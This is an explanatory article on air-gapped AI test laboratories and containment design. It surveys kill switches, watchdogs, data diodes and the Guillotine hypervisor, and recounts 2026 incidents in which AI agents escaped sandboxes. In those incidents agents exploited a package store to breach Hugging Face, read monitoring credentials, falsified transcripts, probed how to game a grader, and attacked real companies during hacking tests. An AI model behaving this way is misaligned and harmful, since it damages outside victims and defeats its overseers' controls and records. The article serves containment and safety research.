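# Air-gapped hardware testbeds for AI prototypes: isolation, signed firmware, watchdogs and kill switches

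## What is an air-gapped AI testbed, and what is it meant to stop?

An air-gapped AI testbed is a laboratory in which researchers run an AI system on hardware that has no wired or wireless network link to the outside world. The testbed includes the machines, the software, the rooms and the staff's procedures. The system under study is called the prototype, such as a model running on servers or a robot that a model steers. The testbed lets researchers observe what a prototype does before they decide to connect it to an outside network.

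The air gap comes from ordinary computer security. TechTarget's glossary entry *air gap (air gapping)* describes a computer that is physically separate from other devices and cannot connect to them by cable or radio, so staff have to move data by hand on a USB drive or similar medium. Military systems, industrial control environments and some government installations may run this way, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). In those settings the gap mostly keeps attackers out, but around an AI prototype it also has to keep the prototype contained. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, calls physical isolation "the containment of last resort".

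### The parts of an imagined laboratory

An air-gapped AI testbed might be a locked room with one rack of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The rack runs an unreleased model whose current task is to find and repair faults in a copy of a large program. The only cables through the wall carry electricity, and staff leave their phones in a locker outside. A small timer circuit connects to the rack's reset line, a second computer reads every command the model issues, and a switch in the corridor cuts the power.

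The model is air-gapped because no network cable leaves the room. A cheaper arrangement is a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by software, typically a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) whose network traffic passes through a filter. A sandboxed model still has a physical route to the internet, and a flaw in the software that blocks this route can open it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of software flaws and found at least one critical flaw reported within the previous two years for every major sandboxing or virtual-machine product they examined. Accelerators add to the risk because their drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. An air gap leaves no network route for a flaw to open, although people still carry media in and out.

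Every board, drive and accelerator in the rack also contains firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its components. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, and that owners may rarely or never update it. Firmware also runs below the operating system, as OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency* points out, so a change to it can persist where ordinary security tools do not check. Wiping the disks between experiments would not remove the change.

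The usual defence is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes the signature, a short string of digits, from the firmware file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. A device with signed firmware runs this check itself and rejects any file that fails.

The timer on the reset line is a watchdog. Software on the rack has to send it a pulse at regular intervals, perhaps every second, and if a pulse does not arrive in time, the watchdog resets or halts the rack. A simple watchdog checks only for these pulses, so it will not stop a model from going through files it has no permission to open as long as the pulses keep coming.

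The supervisor, the second computer, judges conduct by comparing each command with limits that the staff set beforehand. It can block the command or end the run. An event that breaks a limit is called a violation. *Airlock* (2026), a design for sandboxing AI agents, notes that such controls are only as strong as the isolation between supervisor and agent, because an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the policy or rewrite the logs. Who builds the supervisor also matters. A practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted AI-generated code and AI-generated checks kept apart in development: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should."

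The switch in the corridor is the kill switch, which lets a person stop the prototype by cutting power, data links or computation, but cannot undo what the prototype has already done. It is outside the room so that a person can reach it without going through anything the model controls.

### Accidents, thieves and the model itself

Suppose the model deletes the only copy of the test data while repairing the program, or swings a robot arm through a space where a technician is standing. In accidents like these, nobody intended the harm and nothing is trying to hide it, so the useful safeguards are simple: backups, physical guards around the arm, tight limits on what the prototype can write to, a watchdog in case the control software hangs, and a stop button within reach. The air gap contributes little here because it keeps an accident from spreading over a network but doesn't protect a technician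 in the same room.

An air-gapped testbed is also meant to stop theft. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues expected a laboratory with a working prototype to attract espionage, and they also considered that an employee might deliberately release the system for ideological reasons. An intruder might also alter the model or its hardware instead of stealing it. To guard against these threats, the laboratory needs locks, vetted staff, encrypted storage, signed firmware and inspection of incoming mail. A watchdog does not stop theft, because the rack runs normally while someone copies the disk.

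An air-gapped testbed is also meant to stop a prototype from acting beyond its permission. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) illustrates this risk with a thought experiment about Super Mario Brothers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) A system trained only to maximise its score would explore the game's bugs as well as its ordinary moves. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, which lets them set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number its four-byte field can hold. But some research software copies that score into a wider field before passing it to the AI, so the system might be able to get a higher score by changing the value outside the game. A capable enough system would look for flaws in the surrounding software, and then in the server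 it runs on. It would do this only to raise its score, without having escape as a goal. The risk is no longer only hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems.

Safeguards against thieves work poorly against the prototype itself. Encrypting the weights on disk does not restrain a model that is already running. Access controls stop people who lack permission, but the staff authorised the prototype when they loaded it, gave it tools and set it to work. According to a table in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), access control fails against an authorised insider, while export controls and licensing are based on the assumption that the danger is unauthorised misuse and fail once the AI's aims diverge from the user's. To guard against its own prototype, the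 laboratory needs a supervisor that the prototype cannot reach, logs it cannot edit, and hardware it cannot change in a way that outlasts the test.

"Containment" can mean controlling who has access to a model or containing the model itself, which causes some confusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition under which containment measures are largely information security measures that control access, and extend to containing the model only where loss of control is the risk. A company could score well on access control and have done almost nothing to contain the model.

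### Chance faults, design mistakes and circumvention

A safeguard against any threat can fail in different ways, so it is important to know which kind of failure a reliability figure describes.

Some failures are random faults, such as a relay's contacts welding together, a capacitor drying out, or a stray particle flipping a bit in the watchdog's memory. Engineers can estimate how often these faults happen by running many units for a long time, and they can add spares. If a kill switch fails to cut the power once in 100 attempts, and a second, fully independent breaker behind it has the same failure rate, both should fail together about once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100).

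This calculation does not account for design mistakes. Suppose the installer ran the control wires of both breakers through one connector. If the connector comes loose, neither breaker works, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 was never true. Or suppose the program that sends the watchdog its pulses keeps running after the supervisor has crashed. The watchdog will miss that crash every time, however well its parts are made, and so would ten more of the same design. Only review, or a test that happens to create the right condition, will find such a mistake.

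Deliberate circumvention is even worse, because a thief or the prototype itself is looking for the condition that triggers a flaw. A skilled searcher may need only an afternoon to find a flaw that random use would trigger once in a million hours, and can then exploit it on demand. Babcock and colleagues argue that we can't assume we will always be able to power down the hardware, because an AI that understands its situation can come up with strategies to avoid or circumvent the off switch.

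A figure such as "one failure per 10,000 demands", when it comes from component failure rates, covers only random faults. It doesn't measure how well the kill switch would work with a bad wiring plan, or against a prototype that acts to keep the power on. The figure is still useful, because a laboratory whose kill switch often fails by chance should fix that before worrying about subtler problems.

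### From confined programs to the 2017 guidelines

The underlying problem predates any AI that needed confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without it leaking the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the confined program cannot call any other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even the supervisor's routine work gives information away. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from its own slowdowns. Lampson called such routes, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

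Proposals to confine an AI had appeared by the early 1990s. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reports and rejects the engineer Eric Drexler's view that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. In 2002 Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested whether an AI could talk a person into releasing it. He played an AI in sealed hardware that could only exchange text with a "gatekeeper" who had resolved to keep it in. Each game lasted at least two hours, with $10 or $20 at stake. Babcock and colleagues report that he won and that others later repeated the result. The evidence is thin, since there were two games and the rules kept the conversations secret. Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal", but they do show that one determined person may not be enough to keep an AI confined.

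*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that restriction. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review, described containment more broadly, as anything that prevents, detects or otherwise controls interactions between an AGI and humans.

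The 2017 guidelines focus on tools that a laboratory could install, and sort them into five classes: physical isolation, programming languages that prevent a program from introducing new code, operating-system features that withdraw a process's privileges, virtual machines, and emulators that run a program's instructions one at a time under observation. Babcock and colleagues advise combining mechanisms from different classes, because those in the same class tend to share weaknesses.

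They argue that an air gap is not enough on its own, because disconnection does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware itself from lasting modification. The 2016 paper had set out six requirements for a container, and an air gap helps with only part of the first. The container has to close unintended channels, keep the AI away from logs and debugging data, support tripwires (checks that halt the system when something looks wrong), make runs repeatable, restore the hardware to a pristine state afterwards, and stop experiments from signalling to each other.

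The guidelines also grade containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment, such as firewalls and sandboxes, adds little burden. Medium containment slows the work noticeably and might include specialised hardware, or live external supervision that staff test with drills. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence and severely hampers ordinary research. One example limits the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, which are shuffled before anyone sees them. The imagined laboratory, with its separate supervisor and corridor switch, is roughly medium containment.

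### A temporary condition or a permanent one

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what containment is for. Babcock and colleagues write that it is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want to use it for testing while researchers develop systems that learn human values or do not resist correction, and so would not need containment. Yampolskiy, a co-author, similarly argues in *The AI containment problem* that secure long-term confinement is unlikely, but that a good protocol may give researchers a little more time.

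The rival view treats containment as a main safety strategy. Its defenders argue that even imperfect containment lowers the risk, while giving an AI the right goals has to succeed almost perfectly, and that engineers know far more about containment. Part of this idea appears in policy writing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) would grade a country's rules partly on whether they restrict the deployment of systems that nobody can adequately contain, which makes containment a condition of use as well as of research.

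The best objection to permanent containment is Vinge's. He pictured a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one day for them gives the prisoner about 2,700 years to think. The prisoner would in time come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The argument depends on an extreme difference in ability, but its main point holds without one. A confined system is useful only through its output, and output that people act on is a way out. Restricting the output to shuffled yes-or-no answers makes escape harder but removes most of the system's value. The guidelines add that anyone who adopted heavy containment in a competitive field would fall behind. These objections are much weaker against a two-week test whose results nobody puts into practice.

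Temporary containment has its own difficulty because it has to end. Babcock and colleagues expected that an AI that knows it is under test will likely try to pass, even when the test is for a property it lacks. If so, a safe prototype and an unsafe one may both behave well in the room, and staff cannot tell which one they have from weeks of good behaviour alone. Yampolskiy (2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, in which case the time gained through containment leads to no permanent fix. A defender of temporary containment can answer that laboratories also collect other evidence. Staff can inspect the model's internals and plant false escape routes with alarms on them, an idea mentioned in the guidelines. That answer seems right but limited, since a prototype that suspects the alarm will avoid the route. It also depends mostly on the rule for deciding when a prototype may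 leave the room.

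## How did less isolated AI tests fail in 2026?

Several AI prototypes reached outside computers in 2026 before anyone had approved it. None was air-gapped. Their developers and testers relied on sandboxes and network filters, or in one case on little more than instructions. Many were taking tests of hacking skill, with the public versions' safeguards turned off so that testers could measure the models' own abilities.

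### OpenAI's package store and Hugging Face

OpenAI trained and tested its agents (models that work through a task on their own with software tools) in containers, closed-off software environments with no direct internet connection. Many tasks require extra software packages, so OpenAI used a commercial product, Artifactory, to run an internal package store that fetched packages from outside for the containers. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 incident technical report that the containers therefore did not have to contact public registries directly. Some workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache. In the hacking tests, the agents got out mainly through the package store.

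The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but the agent kept looking for a way to do it and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the store. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed, and agents in other containers began to find such notes and add their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the store by using a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets users make a server send requests they have no right to send. An internal team saw some of this activity around the same time.

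OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it offline. Staff then found the break-in, rebuilt the store, revoked a password that many workloads had shared and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and over the next few days they got past the network controls using previously unknown flaws in the store.

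The agents then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for material about their test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

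Impossible tasks explain much of this. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, so when they could not succeed by the intended method, they spent their remaining effort on other methods.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues say the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Within hours the agents had worked out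 how to produce the secret string that counted as a correct answer, but they held back because they wrongly believed the program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the string by cheating.

The investigation was limited because the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, did not examine the earlier training incidents, and had to use AI agents, which they call often unreliable, for much of the reading. On either account of the motive, though, the agents under investigation were trying to get a better score and apparently not to escape for its own sake. Babcock and colleagues' Super Mario thought experiment had described much the same motive.

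Hugging Face noticed first. It caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who went through its published timeline. It went public on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected odd activity inside its own research systems. A day later, staff discovered that credentials their agents held matched those stolen from Hugging Face. This was 55 days after agents first got out through the store, and 12 days after they got out again following the rebuild.

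OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through a new set of monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the people who built the monitors already knew what to look for.

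The package store also shows why counting barriers is risky. OpenAI wanted to keep its agents away from the internet and from each other, but both protections depended on the same store, so both failed with it, like the two breakers wired through one connector. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Tests that were offline only on paper

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude got into the systems of real organisations. All six took place in or around an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI companies.

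In these tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected, and neither company knew. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, a common exercise called capture-the-flag. It mistook the real systems it came across for part of the exercise.

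The worst damage occurred because a fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued anyway. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials Mythos 5 then used. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

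The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise, but it had already done real damage. Anthropic sees the stop as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but adds that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to establish this.

These break-ins went unnoticed for longer than OpenAI's. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July by reading old transcripts. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed them. The internet connection would have been easy to detect by trying to open any outside web page from one of the test machines. Anthropic accepts that checking the network paths beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

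Other companies had used the same environment. OpenAI reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that Irregular told it about a very similar case on 29 July. An OpenAI model, also told that it was offline, had attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular also reported related incidents at other labs, which OpenAI does not name. They probably include Google and Meta, since a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, lists Google DeepMind and Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as developers whose models had recently caused breaches. Neither account gives much more detail about those two cases. Several competing companies, each with its own security staff, depended on one contractor's network settings, and none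 of them seems to have checked those settings from inside the environment.

Anthropic argues that its incidents differ in kind from OpenAI's, because Claude went through an open path and OpenAI's agents broke through a closed one. The distinction is fair, although Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in drawing it. But it leaves out that a model wrongly told it is isolated has less reason to hold back. Being told it had no internet access helped Claude explain away the evidence that its victims were real.

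### Tests with the internet switched on

In a test that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI's post, the agents had permission to attack three connected simulated environments, and their instructions named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. The boundary depended mostly on these instructions, but nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet.

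AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab. In one, Sol opened accounts with outside service providers and used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. In the other, Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the set-up did not work and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

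*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed dozens of other incidents, which vary greatly in seriousness. In some, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. According to The Straits Times, models in training and testing also accessed information on the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and disrupted a government site in Australia. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that wrote thousands of messages on a public wiki to coordinate with each other.

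On 25 May, OpenAI discovered one of the smallest cases, which involved no attack. An unreleased model had to list lakes larger than five square kilometres. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the model computed the right answer, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have a web page to cite.

Outsiders uncovered some of these incidents. *OpenAI stoppt erneut* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an independent researcher reconstructed how OpenAI's agents had pushed a United Nations statistics service to its limits in the spring. The published incidents are probably an undercount, since they include only cases in which somebody kept the logs and later had a reason to read them.

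### The gap of 20 September

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring. A month later an agent got out again. It was being trained on a search task in which it had to identify a blog's author from a few biographical clues. The environment should have limited it to a stored copy of web pages. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried ordinary search engines, but the filter blocked them. It then found it could still reach a public chatbot through the DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses.

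The agent first asked the chatbot for the capital of France, apparently to check that the connection worked, and then asked about the person in its task. It sent at least 20 queries. They don't seem to have harmed any outside system, so this was a much smaller event than the attack on Hugging Face. The weakness was also more ordinary, a configuration mistake in a supporting service that almost every networked computer needs.

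OpenAI's monitoring partly worked this time. It raised an alarm about 12 minutes after the first outside reply, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

The weakness had gone unnoticed for longer than the quick alarm suggests. OpenAI's later review found earlier attempts to reach outside services by the same route, some of which the monitors had rated as less serious than they were. 机器之心 adds that a separate system for detecting abnormal DNS activity did not cover this training environment.

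Before the run, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, this one rested on two assumptions: the live internet was out of the model's reach, and OpenAI's monitors would catch any attempt that got through. The first assumption was false. The second held for the attempt that made the news, but some earlier attempts put it in doubt. OpenAI also notes that the training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, but this evidently did not prevent it.

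OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI may not have found every incident. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, saw evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about that claim.

### Would an air gap have prevented these events?

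An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, because an agent that took over the package store would have had no route out. Staff would have had to fill the store by hand from approved media. But much of the incident happened inside OpenAI, and with an air gap around the same machines, the agents would still have found the message board and tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

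The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They could have done the same in an air-gapped laboratory if its monitoring shared a network with the prototype.

In the tests at Irregular, a room with no network link would have kept Claude from reaching any of its victims, including the company it attacked because of its name. But Anthropic and Irregular already believed the environment was offline, and they would have made the same mistake if a contractor had promised them an air gap and left a cable in place. An air gap is easier to check, though, because an inspector can look for cables and radios, while an offline setting in software may depend on many configuration files that different people maintain.

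AISI's test could not have run behind an air gap in the form its designers wanted. They could have loaded a fixed set of tools in advance, but the test would have been less realistic, because real attackers search for new tools as they go. The same trade-off between realism and safety applies to any training task that needs the live web, and better engineering will not remove it entirely.

The September case is the clearest argument for an air gap. The task needed only a stored copy of web pages, which staff could have placed inside the room, so it did not require an outside connection. Without that connection, the resolver could not have sent a query out of the room.

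The incidents have two main causes, which call for different remedies. In the incident that harmed Hugging Face, OpenAI's one heavily used connection contained flaws that nobody had found. A laboratory cannot repair an unknown flaw, so it has to limit what the connection could reach if it failed, or remove the connection. At Irregular, the cause was a false belief about the network, which a short test from inside the environment would have corrected. The DNS gap falls between these two cases. OpenAI knew about the resolver but was wrong about the filter around it, and a check that tried only ordinary web pages would have missed the mistake.

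Some security specialists see no need for new principles. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as failures of containment. He argues that the basic measures of the past three decades still determine the outcome, and that a properly configured sandbox would have held. This is convincing for the tests at Irregular, where closing the open path would have been enough. It is also partly right about the package store. Nobody could have patched an unknown flaw, but the old rule of giving each component only the access it needs was a reason not to use a shared password or let the store contact the outside world during a hacking test.

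Keeping a sandbox properly configured is difficult. OpenAI warned on 26 August that gaps can open through human error, or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. Within four weeks it had an example of its own. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked in The Straits Times whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and resume training. By November OpenAI's answer was to train its frontier models without live internet access. It describes this approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it also says that highly capable models should not be contained by sandboxing alone.

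The case for an air gap is therefore strongest when a prototype can find unknown flaws and its task does not need the live web. For a weaker model on a harmless task, a sandbox that someone has tested from the inside may well be enough, and it is much cheaper to run.

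## How is a physically isolated AI laboratory laid out?

An isolated laboratory has nested zones, each with its own boundary. The machines that run the model are in the innermost zone, and the laboratory has more reason to trust the equipment and people further out. The imagined single-rack laboratory has most of these boundaries.

### From the rack to the front door

The innermost zone holds the accelerators, the ordinary processors that feed them, and the cables between them. Once a prototype has run there, staff must assume it may have altered any disk or board it could write to. Laboratories usually run many copies of a model on many tasks at once, so the zone also needs barriers between the copies. Copies that can exchange files can help each other cheat, as OpenAI's agents did through the package store.

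The supervisor has its own memory, accounts and passwords, and the prototype cannot log in to it or write to its disks. This separation keeps the prototype from interfering with the checks on its behaviour. It should also stop the prototype from reading monitoring credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The prototype's approved software is kept in storage that it can read but not change. It also gets scratch space, which staff erase after each run. Logs should be kept where the prototype can neither read nor edit them. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend write-once storage for the transcripts of agents' work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage prevents later edits but doesn't prevent false entries, so the supervisor should write the log instead of the prototype.

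Logs can leave the inner zone through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end, so no software change at either end can make data flow backwards. A firewall, which filters network traffic by rules, gives a weaker guarantee because its software can contain flaws.

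A diode has no return path, so the receiver cannot confirm what has arrived or prompt the sender to repeat lost messages, as it would on an ordinary network. Engineers therefore number the messages so that the receiver can detect gaps, and they send important messages more than once. Staff should treat a gap as a warning, since it could mean a dirty connector or a prototype that has interfered with the sender.

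The diode's direction should depend on what it protects. An outward diode keeps the prototype from reading the log store but lets data out, including anything the prototype puts into the log, so the log store has to stay inside the laboratory's air gap. In *flexHEG*, a talk on security hardware for AI chips, Davidad describes an inward diode, which lets data in and nothing out. A chip behind one could receive new rules every ten minutes, or check its location from authenticated satellite signals, without sending a reply. Installing a diode in each direction between the same two networks recreates a two-way connection.

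The prototype's weights, tasks, software packages and security updates must all enter by a controlled route. Staff take a drive to an inspection computer that has no connection to the rack. They check every file against an approved list, verify its signature, and copy it to a clean drive that stays in the building. The clean drive keeps hidden changes to the original drive's firmware from reaching the rack. Copying rarely causes the delay, since even a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes and fits on one drive. Inspecting a large collection of software or web pages takes much longer. Once a drive has touched the rack, it should not leave the laboratory, so staff need a way to destroy old drives there.

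The room keeps out unauthorised people and unapproved devices. For AI chips, Davidad proposes a physical enclosure with sensors for thermal, mechanical and electrical interference. The enclosure would also emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask leaking signals, and disable the processor if it detected tampering. A laboratory could protect a whole room with similar sensors and masking. Inspectors also have to check the building's own equipment, because cooling units, power meters and door locks often contain networked controllers, and one with a mobile connection would break the air gap.

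Some companies already control access to rooms and servers to prevent theft. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* describes fingerprint scans, offline servers and a ban on unapproved internet use. OpenAI introduced these measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek allegedly trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

The rack should be on a different electrical circuit from the supervisor and the log store, so that staff can cut its power and still have a record of its last seconds. Data centres usually have batteries that take over when the mains supply fails, so the kill switch has to sit between the batteries and the rack. A switch on the mains side would leave the prototype running on battery power.

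Staff are part of the layout because their work takes them across every boundary. It is safer if different people run the prototype, approve imports and approve anything that leaves, so that one deceived or disloyal person cannot complete a transfer alone. Small teams will find this hard to keep up, because if every import needs two signatures, people will be tempted to save up their requests for one hurried session.

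### Four arrangements that people call air-gapped

People use "air-gapped" for at least four arrangements. The strictest is a computer whose network cards and radios have been removed, so malicious software cannot turn them on. Data moves only on media that people carry. This arrangement suits only small models or a single server, because a large model usually runs on several machines that constantly exchange data.

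A closed internal network connects the laboratory's machines only to each other. The laboratory is still air-gapped because no link crosses its outer boundary. However, a problem on one machine can spread to all the others, and a visiting technician who plugs in a laptop with a mobile connection can expose the whole network to the internet.

A laboratory with a one-way link is permanently connected to the outside, but data can cross the link in only one direction. Davidad calls this "half air-gapped". An inward link still exposes the laboratory to malicious data, and an outward link still allows secrets to leak. Neither lets a prototype both send data to an outside computer and receive replies, which browsing the web requires.

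The weakest arrangement is a network that is still cabled to the outside, with firewall rules blocking all traffic out. The July hacking tests ran this way, with no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026), but with a connected package store. The isolation depends on every rule and service along the path, and any of them can change without anyone entering the room.

Strictly speaking, only the computer without network hardware and the closed internal network are air-gapped. The other two can still be good choices, but a laboratory that uses them should say so, because people will assume that "air-gapped" means no link exists.

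### The Guillotine design

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed public designs for separating a model from its supervisor. Guillotine is a hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, but it uses specially designed chips and physical switches as well as software. The paper reports no prototype or measurements, so nobody knows how well the design would work or how much it would slow a model down.

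Ordinary processors run the hypervisor and the programs it confines on the same cores, the units that carry out instructions. Both leave traces in shared parts such as the cache, a small fast memory, and a program can sometimes use timing to work out what the hypervisor has been doing. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory. No wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model could not read it even if the software had a flaw.

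Wires run from the hypervisor cores to the model cores, and through them a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, make it run one instruction at a time, wipe it, or cut its power. The hypervisor core also locks the model's memory so that the model cannot add program code while running. Mickens and colleagues include this lock because they worry about a model that rewrites itself to become more capable.

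The model reaches disks, networks and accelerators only through ports, which are channels that the hypervisor grants and monitors. To use a port, the model writes a request into a small area of shared memory and sends an interrupt, which signals a hypervisor core to handle the request. That core checks the request, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared memory. A limit on the rate of interrupts stops the model from flooding the hypervisor with requests.

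This lets the hypervisor record everything that goes in or out. A misbehaviour detector then checks the record, but Mickens and colleagues deliberately leave the detector as a "black box". They suggest several methods for it, such as filtering outputs or interrupting the model when its internal activity looks dangerous. The design can give a detector good evidence and act on its decisions, but it can't ensure that those decisions are correct.

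Every request to the accelerators has to go through a hypervisor core, which could slow the model considerably. The hypervisor would presumably also need the accelerators' complicated driver software, but Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program is free of certain errors. Davidad is optimistic about such proofs, but he says it would take a great deal of work to add and verify Nvidia's drivers in seL4, a small operating-system core that already has such a proof.

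The control console is an administrators' computer with its own wires to the hypervisor cores. Before loading a model, it requests attestation, a signed report of which software the machine has started. The console sends the model only to a genuine Guillotine chip running a genuine Guillotine hypervisor. People also periodically inspect the tamper-evident hardware for damaged parts and for added ones, in case the model has persuaded a technician to install something.

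Guillotine then has six isolation levels:

| Level | What the model can use | Processor cores | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | All granted ports, under supervision | On | Connected |
| 2. Probation | Restricted ports, extra logging, or both | On | Connected |
| 3. Severed | No ports | On, for inspection | Connected |
| 4. Offline | Nothing | Off | Disconnected, but staff can reconnect them |
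| 5. Decapitation | Nothing | Off | Damaged, so staff have to replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Nothing | Destroyed | Destroyed |

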